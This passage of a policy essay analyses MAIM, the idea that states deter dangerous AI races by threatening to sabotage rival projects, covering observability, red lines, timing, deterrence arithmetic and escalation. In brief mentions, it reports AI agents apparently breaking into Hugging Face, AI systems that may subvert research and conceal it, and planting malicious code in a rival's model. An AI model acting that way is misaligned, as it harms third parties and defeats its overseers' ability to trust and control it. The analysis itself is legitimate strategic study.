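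Rehman and colleagues at RAND pointed out that a state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little extra incentive to stop. David Abecassis similarly argued that sabotage would not harm a determined rival enough to stop it.

Suppose a state is considering a project that costs 100, would be worth 1,000 if it succeeded, and has a 50% chance of success without interference. Rivals threaten sabotage that would work 70% of the time, which cuts the chance of success to 15%. The project's expected value is then 150, which still exceeds its cost, so the state goes ahead. But if the state must spend another 75 on protection to keep the saboteurs' success rate down to 70%, the total cost rises to 175 and the project is no longer worthwhile.

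If the prize were worth 10,000, the state would continue even then. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might, and argue that MAIM would still be useful. The money spent on protection, 43% of the total in this example, would not buy chips or pay researchers, so the race would slow down. If rivals made their most severe threats against the most dangerous methods, especially an intelligence recursion, the state would also have a reason to choose safer ones. And a state that kept fortifying its project while refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions, giving others better grounds for their response.

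The last of these benefits is the least certain, because a government that fortified its data centres for fear of attack would look much the same from outside as one that was planning to dominate the world.

Hendrycks and Khoja also dispute Rehman and colleagues' charge that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". They think that description fits the pursuit of total dominance. They say other states could treat that pursuit as an act of war, and that sabotage in response would be self-defence. This is persuasive if the project is a bid for dominance. But a company that automates its research to make better products may have no such aim, and its own government and a foreign one could disagree about what its data centre is for.

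MAIM's advocates blame many of the other dangers that critics raise on the race. Governments would struggle to see each other's progress, and a sudden breakthrough could cause panic, whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. That seems right, but MAIM may still affect those dangers, because its advocates encourage governments to prepare for sabotage and regard it as legitimate. Whether MAIM reduces the risk overall depends on how many of the stabilising measures governments adopt along with the threat.

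The most constructive part of the restatement presents deterrence as a route to agreements. Wary rivals are unlikely to stop dangerous research unless each can detect cheating and respond to it. Spying and sabotage are crude ways to do both. A government that would otherwise refuse inspections might accept them if the alternative was to have its projects disabled on suspicion. Formal verification could then gradually replace espionage, with sabotage kept as the penalty for breaking the rules.

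### The prediction and the recommendation

MAIM is both a forecast of how states will behave and advice about what they should do, and a person can accept the forecast but reject the advice. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, calls the forecast "descriptive MAIM" and the advice "normative MAIM", and notes that critics have often confused the two.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM is already the default, but in the March 2025 interview Hendrycks said he was describing "where the world might be at later" and was not claiming that China was discussing such a strategy. Both statements can be true if "default" means only that rivals are able to sabotage AI projects. But that ability deters leaders only if they know about the threat and take it seriously.

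Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts numbers on the forecast. He assumes for simplicity that the United States is ahead and that China is the potential saboteur, and he breaks the argument into three claims:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70%).
- If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
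- If both are true, the United States will back down and not risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying Delaney's probabilities gives about a 25% chance that the forecast comes true. On the same figures, if China does attack, there is a 40% chance that the attacks fail to make the United States back down. The overall chance of this outcome, the most dangerous one, is 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4).

These are one researcher's judgments, and his definition of the second claim leaves out the possibility that threats alone would work. If China's threats were so convincing that the United States never started a race, China would have no need to attack. The second claim would then be false, even though this would be the best result MAIM could have. The probability that sabotage or the threat of it holds back an American project could therefore be somewhat higher than 25%.

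*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME opinion article that summarises the plan, presents MAIM as a strategy to combine with nonproliferation and investment in American industry. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks. This is consistent with recommending MAIM, since a deterrent is meant to make attacks unnecessary. But a threat deters only if rivals believe that someone would carry it out, so a government that adopted the strategy would have to be ready to attack even if it hoped never to.

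Delaney argues that the choice between supporting MAIM and supporting an American race depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much better or worse a future dominated by the United States would be than one shared with China. Someone who thinks safety research needs many more years might accept a considerable risk of war to get them, but someone who expects a nuclear war to do lasting damage to civilisation and thinks the safety problem is manageable would not.

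These views lead to opposite policies. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should want remote data centres and avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening and don't have to resort to missiles. They might even want to make China more worried about an American race. Supporters of racing should want hardened data centres, training spread over many sites, and a credible American promise to retaliate severely against sabotage. They should also want the United States to assure China that it doesn't intend to crush it. He thinks both groups should fund research on verification, which would give their governments the option of an enforceable agreement later.

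## Whether rivals could see the danger and agree on a red line

A threat to sabotage a dangerous AI project works only if the state making the threat can tell when a project has become dangerous. The rival also has to know roughly what would provoke an attack, or it can't avoid provoking one. A red line is an activity that a state says or implies it will act to stop. For automated AI research, it is difficult to draw a red line and probably harder to tell whether a rival has crossed it.

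### What a state can learn without permission

Large data centres are the easiest part of an AI project to find. Satellites can photograph the buildings, infrared cameras can detect their heat, and analysts can look for unusual loads on the power grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for training, at about 130 megawatts. It also cites a 2023 estimate that only about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts, enough for some 7,700 of those chips. An intelligence agency could regularly monitor that many sites.

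A determined government could hide some of this. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a secret site with similar reactors could run 100,000 chips without drawing power from the grid. Methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from any other bunker.

The larger gap is that power use shows roughly how many chips are running but not whether they are serving customers or doing research. Software progress also makes projects harder to detect by reducing the number of chips they need. If better methods cut a project to 200 chips, it would need only about a quarter of a megawatt and would no longer appear on any list of large sites.

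Chip purchases give an earlier warning because companies must buy chips before running them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, suggests also checking statements and records from suppliers of the many other specialised components data centres need, which could expose a hidden site. However, developers are getting better at spreading training over many smaller clusters, which are harder to find. Sales records also miss smuggled chips and reveal little about the buyer's purpose.

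Anyone can also estimate a company's headcount from LinkedIn, but headcount may not reveal that the company is automating its research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect human work to become more valuable until AI systems can do all of it, so headcount could stay high or even rise shortly before full automation.

Published models and papers show what a developer could do when it finished them, which may be months before their release. Chan and colleagues warn that "substantial automation could occur without external visibility". Espionage is the only one of these methods that could directly reveal how much research AI systems do and how closely people supervise them. The information could come from a human source, a leak or an intercepted message, but getting it depends on having the right access at the right moment.

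### Arnold's observability argument

Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers in August 2025 that these gaps are serious enough to undermine deterrence by sabotage. He identified four problems.

- Governments may watch the wrong things. Compute, chips and data centres are imperfect proxies for progress, and Arnold wants states to give equal attention to new algorithms, new architectures and ways of learning from less data.
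- Progress may come in bursts. A developer could make a breakthrough, and deploy it or lose control of it, before a rival's analysts had a clear picture.
- The work is scattered. At least a dozen American companies were developing frontier models when he wrote, some of them across several sites, and there were more in Europe.
- Spying can itself cause a crisis. A spy who learns how far a project has got may also learn how to copy it, and a state that expects sabotage has good reason to spread false information that understates its progress.

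Arnold's example of the first problem is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that needed much less money and hardware than leading American models. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. The case supports his point about algorithms, though officials learned of the advance because DeepSeek published its model, which a secret government project would not do.

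Arnold thinks the Chinese can observe their rival more easily than the Americans can, because security at American companies is lax and an open society is easier to spy on. American agencies benefit from the open models that many Chinese companies release. But Chinese companies have close ties to a state that they must assist on request, and he expects them to be much harder to infiltrate.

He predicts both false alarms and missed threats. In one example, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States sabotages the project, China retaliates, and the two countries begin to escalate over a misreading. In the other example, American spies miss a powerful new model architecture, the United States does nothing, and China reaches superintelligence first.

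A state monitoring a rival's AI projects can reduce false alarms if it accepts missing more dangerous projects, and vice versa. Suppose 5 of a rival's 100 large AI projects are dangerous, and a set of warning signs flags 90% of the dangerous projects and 10% of the harmless ones. The signs would flag about 14 projects, 68% of them harmless. A stricter standard might flag only 2% of the harmless projects but catch only half of the dangerous ones. In that case, 43% of the flagged projects would still be harmless, and the state would miss two or three dangerous ones.

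Fear pushes states towards the looser standard for when to attack. Arnold points out that a government may consider a missed breakthrough fatal and a mistaken attack harmful but survivable. Each side knows that the other thinks this way, so each has a reason to attack first. He still considers deterrence by sabotage a useful starting point, and wants states to track more indicators and set clear thresholds for acting.

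Hendrycks and Khoja's answer, that poor visibility is a danger of the race itself, doesn't help a government decide which data centre to attack.

### No obvious point to act

A nuclear launch is a single, unmistakable event. Wildeford and his co-author Delaney think AI development has no equivalent, because a state could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Strategists call this salami slicing. Countries without nuclear weapons face an earlier red line, since building a bomb is enough to provoke a response. Wildeford and Delaney think that line is also much clearer than any in AI.

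In a post on X, Hendrycks gave "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research" as an example of a red line. This is an intelligence recursion, and he expected one to take months and to be visible enough for rivals to disrupt it.

David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), tests this proposal against conditions from the study of deterrence. A red line must be one that a rival has to cross to do what you fear, and you must be able to monitor it and explain it clearly. He thinks a recursion comes so late that drawing the line there leaves almost no margin. AI systems would be allowed to write software on their own but not to do research on their own, and it is a very small step for the same systems to go from one to the other.

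Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make a recursion possible, creates other difficulties. A model that programs better than its predecessors will usually be better at AI research too, even if nobody intended it. Developers can't reliably predict a new model's abilities, and they can extend those abilities after training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

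Inspections would help, but Abecassis finds it circular to rely on the threat of sabotage to make a rival accept them, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, but the rival would probably see that as blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has brought down the American power grid. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence behaviour. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a red line at "AGI" would be too vague to work, but they think governments could start with a rough line and clarify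 it through regular talks.

A weakness of the cyber comparison is that a rival may not know whether a recursion has happened at all, and that ambiguity can lead it to attack a harmless project. When a power grid fails, both governments know that it has failed. The ambiguity is about how the victim will respond, which can make a leader cautious.

The word "fully" also leaves a loophole. A company could avoid crossing the red line by having one person approve every decision its AI systems make, even if that person never refused anything.

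### Whether there would be time

Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to Abecassis the view that a recursion might run its course in days or weeks. His essay gives no figure and mentions only that some people think it could move too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give "months to years", though they don't name any. Either way, a rival can stop a recursion only if

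time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until the lead is out of reach

In Chan and colleagues' growth example, the pace of progress doubles about nine and a half months after full automation, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, which can serve as a rough deadline. If outsiders can recognise the acceleration only once the pace has doubled, and only from models that reach the public four months later, they would detect it after about 13.5 months. A source inside the company might report it after two months.

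The one-month case fits the same curve into 30 days. OpenAI needed about a week to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so detection within a week would be difficult but conceivable. In October 1962, Kennedy announced a blockade six days after learning of the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

| Length of acceleration | Rival's evidence | Detect | Decide | Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
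| 17 months | Released models | 13.5 months | 1 month | 1 month | 15.5 months |
| 17 months | Source inside the company | 2 months | 1 month | 1 month | 4 months |
| 1 month | Released models | 4.5 months | 1 month | 1 month | 6.5 months |
| 1 month | Source inside the company | 7 days | 6 days | 3 days | 16 days |

With 17 months available, a rival with a good source has more than a year to spare, while one that relies on released models has only six weeks, or none if the lead becomes decisive earlier.

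If rivals had only one month to act, released models would be useless as a warning. A rival with an intelligence source could still act in time, but only if it trusted a single week of reporting and had already prepared its attack, since sophisticated cyberattacks can take months to plan. A government worried about such a short deadline might authorise its cyber forces to attack without waiting for a political decision. That would save six days but remove the best chance of catching a false alarm.

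The one-month case seems unlikely to begin from today's methods. The first doubling of software quality would have to take about eight days, far less time than a full training run, so nearly all the gains would have to come from techniques that didn't involve training a new model. Full automation would probably also be preceded by some warning, because companies are handing over their research to AI gradually.

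Progress that starts slowly can still finish quickly. In the 17-month example, the pace doubles in the last two months, from five times its starting level to ten times. A state that noticed only then would have about as little time to respond as in a very fast recursion. The timing objection is therefore strongest when combined with Arnold's, because months of warning help only a rival that can see the early stages.

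### Indicators that could define a line

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics for tracking how much research AI systems do and whether people can still oversee it. The metrics are meant to inform companies and regulators, so most require data from inside the company. The table lists the metrics that seem most relevant to a red line.

| Indicator | What outsiders could see | Weakness as a red line |
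|---|---|---|
| Number of AI researchers | A rough count from public profiles | May stay high until AI systems can do everything |
| Division of compute between research, training and customers | A rough estimate from spending | Also changes with customer demand |
| Compute as a share of R&D spending | Little without detailed accounts | Bigger training runs raise it too |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed test score | Results from released models | Reveals faster progress late, and not its cause |
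| Actions AI systems may take without human approval | Almost nothing | Practice may differ from the written rules |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Only what companies disclose | AI systems may conceal the attempts |

The list of actions AI systems are permitted to take comes closest to what Hendrycks and colleagues mean by a recursion. A rule that AI systems may not start a large training run or deploy a successor without human approval would be fairly clear, and companies have to decide such permissions anyway. But a rival could hardly learn what a company permits without a spy or the company's cooperation. Outsiders can estimate indicators such as headcount and spending, but these could all change for ordinary commercial reasons.

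A percentage of automated research is less precise than it looks. Anthropic's figure of 26% refers to work done under high-level human supervision, which by definition falls short of a recursion. A red line at 90% would also depend on what people counted. AI systems wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, so the company would have been close to a 90% line for code but far from one for all research.

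The same percentage is also a poor measure of speed. Suppose AI systems do their share of the work 100 times as fast as people, the rest takes as long as before, and there are always enough chips.

| Share of research automated | Speed of research as a whole |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

The last ten percentage points of automation make research about 11 times faster, while the first 26 make little difference. Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe the same problem, in which a company could automate nearly everything and still have to wait for people to set its research direction. Automating that final task could speed up progress dramatically while hardly changing automation metrics. On this evidence, a red line at 26% would be too early. At 90% the danger might be real, but a government that waited to confirm the figure could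 easily act too late.

AI companies have set their own thresholds, mainly to decide on safeguards. Anthropic's threshold is met when AI compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement if it is as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's threshold has the advantage of measuring the effect that rivals fear. But in the growth example, the pace doubles only after nine and a half months, by which time a rival would have used up more than half of its time.

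*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither company has linked the automation metrics it publishes to limits on its work. It also finds no sharp cut-off for excessive automation in the proposals by Chan, Padarath and colleagues. Companies might also understate their automation to avoid government intervention, and they would be much more tempted to do so if a high figure could lead to a foreign attack.

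Abecassis would draw the line at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, either of which a rival could monitor with satellites and trade records long before a recursion began. But that line would also rule out a great deal of harmless AI. MIRI accepts some loss of benefits because it wants to prevent advanced AI development altogether, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want ordinary AI to spread through the economy. A government that shares their aim will find an early line too restrictive, but to enforce a later one it will need much better intelligence than satellites can provide.

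### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The American and Chinese governments have had trouble agreeing that the danger exists. When their officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time of the meeting, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. In November 2024, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. That line was much easier to accept because neither side had to give up a technology it wanted.

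Attitudes changed in 2026, partly because Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. In September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios). In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that the countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

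Even this channel needs a threshold for which incidents to report. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

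These thresholds apply to events that have already happened, but a red line on automated research would have to cover work that had not yet harmed anyone. The channel could still prevent some of the mistaken attacks that Arnold fears, because a government alarmed by a stockpile of chips could ask about it before attacking. It would do less to prevent missed breakthroughs, since a state racing in secret would have no reason to answer honestly. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues were still urging governments to clarify whether and how they would deter another country from scaling up automated research.

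## Whether sabotage would work, be believed and stay limited

A state that detected a rival's intelligence recursion in time would still have to stop it. The threat of an attack would be enough only if the rival believed that the attack would come and that it would hurt. If the threat failed and the state attacked, both governments would have to keep the attack from growing into a war. Managing all of this at once would be hard, because the attacks most likely to stay limited would probably delay a large AI project by months at most, while those that might delay it by years would look like acts of war.

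### How much delay an attack could buy

An attacker can destroy chips and buildings far more easily than knowledge. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive, so a developer can keep copies in several places. Most of the researchers, their code and their past results would also survive the loss of a data centre. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the developer could rebuild or move its training to another site. Distributed training, which spreads one training run over several sites, would leave fewer sites worth attacking on their own.

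Abecassis, writing for MIRI, expects most forms of sabotage to slow a project without stopping it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering and return to the last good copy. Malware could damage the chips themselves, but even Stuxnet probably destroyed only a small share of Iran's centrifuges, and AI chips vary more in design than those centrifuges did and belong to several operators. Someone who saw the attack spreading could also switch off the power. Bombing would also be limited in reach. Mazarr thinks that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

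But an attacker may not need to hit hundreds of targets. If only a few sites have enough chips for an intelligence recursion, destroying those would force the developer onto smaller, slower sites. Delaney notes in a later essay that compute is still very centralised and relatively easy to damage. Protecting it would take time and money, and a rival could use that time to catch up.

The length of the delay would depend heavily on whether new chips kept arriving. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, so it doubles roughly every seven months. If one country's stock grows at the same rate, and an attack destroys a share f of it while suppliers keep delivering on schedule, the country needs ln(1 + f) ÷ ln(3.3) years to regain its earlier stock. Losing half its chips would set it back about four months, and losing all of them about seven. To cause a six-month delay, Delaney's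 threshold for successful sabotage, the attacker would have to destroy about 82% of the chips.

These figures may be too low, because new chips need buildings and power, and the attacker could strike again. They may also be too high, because a developer could move chips from serving customers to research. If a company used 40% of its chips for research and lost half of all its chips, it could continue its research in full by dropping most of its other services.

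Stopping deliveries for a year would add a year to each figure. Hendrycks and Khoja say that powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years, but they give no data. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, and Chinese models are still only about four to eight months behind. But those trade controls are leaky, and a real blockade could do much more. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips are made in Taiwan. To cut off American supplies, China would probably have to act against Taiwan, which would start the conflict that both governments already fear most.

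Delaney describes another attack that could cause years of delay. A few nuclear explosions high above the United States could produce electromagnetic pulses that damage power grids and electronics across the continent. The attack would also cut power to hospitals and water systems, and the United States would have good reason to treat it as the start of a nuclear war.

The delay may also be shorter if the attack comes late. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models how the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls once someone has demonstrated it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. The paper is about keeping dangerous AI away from untrustworthy actors, but the same trend would help a developer rebuild a finished system after an attacker destroyed it. The developer would know that its method worked, and repeating it would cost less than the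 first attempt.

Some sabotage destroys nothing. Delaney suggests that China might hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, which could make the United States unwilling to trust the model with military work. A false claim would take little effort, and the developer might have trouble disproving it. A reader commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay adds that stealing a model's weights is arguably a maiming attack too, because it narrows the gap between the two states. But theft does not reduce the danger of losing control of the system, and it leaves two governments running it.

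War games give some support to the view that sabotage slows AI without stopping it. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He calls this a limited sample. The games are also better evidence of what players choose to do than of what an attack would achieve, because the organisers decide how much damage each attack does.

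A delay of a few months might satisfy a government that only wants to catch up, but one that wants to prevent superintelligence altogether would have to keep attacking. In the growth example from Chan and colleagues, progress becomes ten times as fast about 17 months after full automation. Sabotage that cut the pace of research by a third throughout would delay that point to about 25 months.

### Whether the threat would change a government's mind

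A threat might not deter even if everyone believed it. Rehman and colleagues at RAND, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, write that stopping "would entail essentially the same costs" as being attacked.

A simple rule shows when this objection holds. A state that races wins a prize V unless rivals stop it, which they do with probability s. Racing costs k whatever happens. If rivals stop the state, it also suffers an extra penalty c, beyond the loss of the project. Counting voluntary restraint as zero, the state races when

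(1 − s)V > sc + k

If the RAND argument is right, c is close to zero, because sabotage only takes away something the state would have given up anyway. Rivals can then deter the race only if s is above 1 − k/V. With a cost k of 10, they would need a more than 90% chance of success if the prize V is 100, and more than 99% if it is 1,000.

| Situation | s | V | c | k | (1 − s)V | sc + k | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
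| Sabotage only wrecks the project | 0.8 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 | Races |
| Sabotage brings a further penalty | 0.8 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 26 | Stops |
| The same penalty, but a 40% chance that no attack comes | 0.48 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 52 | 19.6 | Races |
| The same penalty, but a much larger prize | 0.8 | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 200 | 26 | Races |
| The state spends 15 on protection that fails | 0.8 | 100 | 0 | 25 | 20 | 25 | Stops |
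| The state spends 15 on protection that partly works | 0.6 | 100 | 0 | 25 | 40 | 25 | Races |

Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion from deterrence theory. Strategists often consider threats of denial more stable than threats of punishment, but denial may deter too little unless it makes failure almost certain. If sabotage can only delay an AI project, a government that wants to deter will have to threaten targets outside the project, such as other industries or military bases. In terms of the rule, the government has to raise c because it can't raise s far enough, which makes its threats much more dangerous to carry out.

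The rule assumes that governments only compare expected gains. Abecassis notes that a cautious leader might give up a project with a high chance of failure even when the average result favoured continuing, which would help deterrence. But fear of a rival could push the same leader to gamble. Governments may also let private companies carry on because they fear that any intervention would make them lose the race.

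Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the cost of protection would slow a determined state. The last two rows of the table show the limits of this reply. Protection that fails makes racing less attractive, but a state that finds protection that works may become more eager to race.

Their better argument is that rivals can aim the threat at the most dangerous methods. Suppose an intelligence recursion offers a prize of 100 and a slower, supervised programme offers 60, and each costs 10. Without a threat, the recursion is worth 90 and the supervised programme 50, so the state chooses the recursion. If rivals would sabotage only the recursion, with an 80% chance of success, its value falls to 10 and the state chooses the supervised programme. Any success rate above 40% would be enough. Threats far too weak to make a state give up AI development can therefore still change how it develops AI. This is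 a good reply to the RAND objection, as long as rivals can tell the two methods apart and the slower one is safer.

A reward for holding back can also replace much of the threat. In the first row of the table, racing is worth 10 more than stopping, so an offer worth slightly more than 10, such as a guaranteed share of the benefits of AI, would change the decision. A penalty would have to be larger to have the same effect, because it applies only if rivals succeed in stopping the project. Abecassis suggests studying such rewards alongside threats.

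The state also has to consider what happens if it stops and its rival doesn't. In the second row, racing is worth −6, so the state prefers to stop. But suppose stopping brings a 10% chance of domination by the rival, an outcome worth −100, and racing would avoid that risk. Stopping is then worth −10, so the state races. Deterrence under MAIM therefore has to be mutual, because a state can safely hold back only if it could also disrupt its rival. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that stability depends on both sides having enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage.

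*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models these incentives without sabotage. Two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline programme and a faster one that gives less weight to safety. Exactly one develops AGI, and it receives a larger payoff if it is first. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of going faster, both tend to accelerate. When the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. A credible threat of sabotage would reduce the expected advantage of being first, so it could move the countries from the first situation to the second. The model can't test whether it would, because neither country can attack.

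A threat also has to be believed. In the third row of the table, where the chance that the rival would attack at all is 60%, the penalty needed to stop the race rises from 12.5 to 87.5. Wildeford and Delaney see reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Governments treat training an AI model as a normal activity and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage, and fear of the victim's response could also deter the attacker. Delaney adds in his own essay that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so American leaders might take a real one for a bluff.

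Hendrycks and Khoja reply that attitudes can change quickly, and that people in 1930 would have found mutual assured destruction absurd. A government could also show it was serious by starting with a small cyberattack and then waiting. That is probably the most convincing signal available, but it means carrying out part of the threat to make the rest believable.

### How an attack could spread

A state that sabotages a rival's AI project can't control how the rival responds. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the 2018 US nuclear posture review said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. An American president would be very unlikely to do so over a ruined training run, which would kill nobody. But China couldn't be sure how much damage would provoke a nuclear response, especially if an attack on a data centre also brought down the local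 power grid.

Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American policy as an example of a vague threat that works, but it also counts against their argument. If uncertainty about American retaliation deters China from attacking power stations, it may also deter China from sabotaging data centres, which would make MAIM much weaker.

Short delays make escalation more likely, because the attacker has to strike repeatedly. Suppose covert sabotage can escalate to an overt cyberattack, then a physical attack, then wider hostilities, and each step has a 30% chance of leading to the next. A single episode then reaches wider hostilities 2.7% of the time. If each episode delays a project by six months, a three-year delay takes six episodes, and the risk of reaching wider hostilities at least once rises to about 15%. The true probabilities are unknown, and the episodes would not be independent, because the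 two governments might learn to keep sabotage limited, or each attack might make the victim angrier.

A victim of sabotage could blame and retaliate against the wrong country. Wildeford and Delaney warn that AI could imitate another state's coding style and ways of communicating. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, since it can't otherwise compete in AI. If Russia attacked an American data centre and made the attack look Chinese, the United States might retaliate against China. Even if MAIM can deter without attribution, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, a victim that wants to retaliate still has to identify the attacker.

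The attacker might not be a state. OpenAI took about a week to work out that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. If the agents had damaged a Chinese AI company instead, Chinese leaders might have spent that week believing the United States was attacking them.

Secret sabotage can also mislead a state about its own strength. Rendall and colleagues describe a government entering a confrontation without knowing that an earlier cyberattack has compromised its systems. Both sides might then expect to win a war, because only the attacker knows about the sabotage.

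Pressure to strike early adds to these dangers. Mazarr argues that a state which reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could prevent the attack, so the rivals could threaten it effectively only for a limited time. Because neither side could be sure when that time was running out, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Root's game-theoretic study for RAND, published in June 2026, also finds that the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the competition less stable. It starts with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. The two countries would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, and each one strengthens the incentives to compete. The result supports the prediction that states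 would sabotage each other, but it counts against recommending MAIM. In the basic game both countries carry out the sabotage and end up poorer than if they had cooperated, whereas advocates of MAIM hope that the threat alone will make both hold back.

The result for repeated rounds is surprising, because repetition often helps cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma by letting players punish cheating later. Repetition helps less if one player might win a round so completely that the other can't respond, as may be true in a race for a decisive advantage.

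People playing the game *Intelligence Rising* have sometimes behaved similarly. Players typically form four teams, representing technology companies and governments such as the United States and China, and act out a race to advanced AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that teams playing governments sometimes turned to military action when they thought they were falling behind, to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers said they had grown more concerned about this over time. In their games, disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it, and made relations between the players less stable. Players risk nothing when they start a war, so the games probably exaggerate how readily a real government would attack, but they do suggest that the idea occurs to people quite naturally once they believe they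 are losing.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect a shared understanding of the escalation ladder to limit such panic. Delaney thinks China would begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, leaving time to negotiate. The attacks on Iran's nuclear programme stayed limited, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. American leaders might also regard a strike on the largest US AI companies as an attack on the whole US economy.

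### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make mutual assured destruction work. They conclude that MAIM lacks four of them and that the other three are in doubt. Two of the missing conditions are clear red lines and visible attacks. The table covers four other conditions.

| Condition | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The victim knows who launched the missiles | Sabotage may look like an accident or another country's work |
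| Surviving forces | Submarines and mobile missiles can strike back after a first strike | It is unclear whether a state could still respond after an attack with advanced AI |
| Certainty of the response | Some retaliating warheads would almost certainly get through | Sabotage may fail, or only delay the project |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know that a first strike would bring devastating retaliation | Governments do not yet share a clear idea of what would provoke sabotage |

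Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs no retaliation, and that MAD has lasted even though its assumptions have often fit reality poorly. Their reply fairly answers the narrower objection that MAIM can't deter without attribution or a retaliatory force, but it is much weaker on whether a crisis would stay under control.

MAD gives leaders a reason to wait, but under MAIM a state that waits may lose its chance to act. Mazarr therefore says that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War. MAIM would operate alongside MAD, because the saboteur's conventional and nuclear forces would still deter some kinds of retaliation. Nuclear weapons had made rivals more cautious with each other, but MAIM would give them a new reason to attack first.

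### Hardening and retaliation instead

Wildeford and Delaney describe a version of the opposite policy, making sabotage fail, in which the United States commits in advance to massive retaliation, hardens its AI projects and hides their progress. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without strong coordination on red lines and escalation. It would also leave a decisive American victory possible, which some people value because they expect a more liberal and democratic world to follow.

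A policy of hardening AI projects and threatening retaliation gives rivals less reason to sabotage them, because hardening makes an attack less likely to work and the threat makes it riskier. The policy also doesn't require anyone to recognise an intelligence recursion from outside. A government with spare sites and secure copies of its models could take time to investigate a suspicious failure before responding, much as a nuclear power can check whether an alarm is false.

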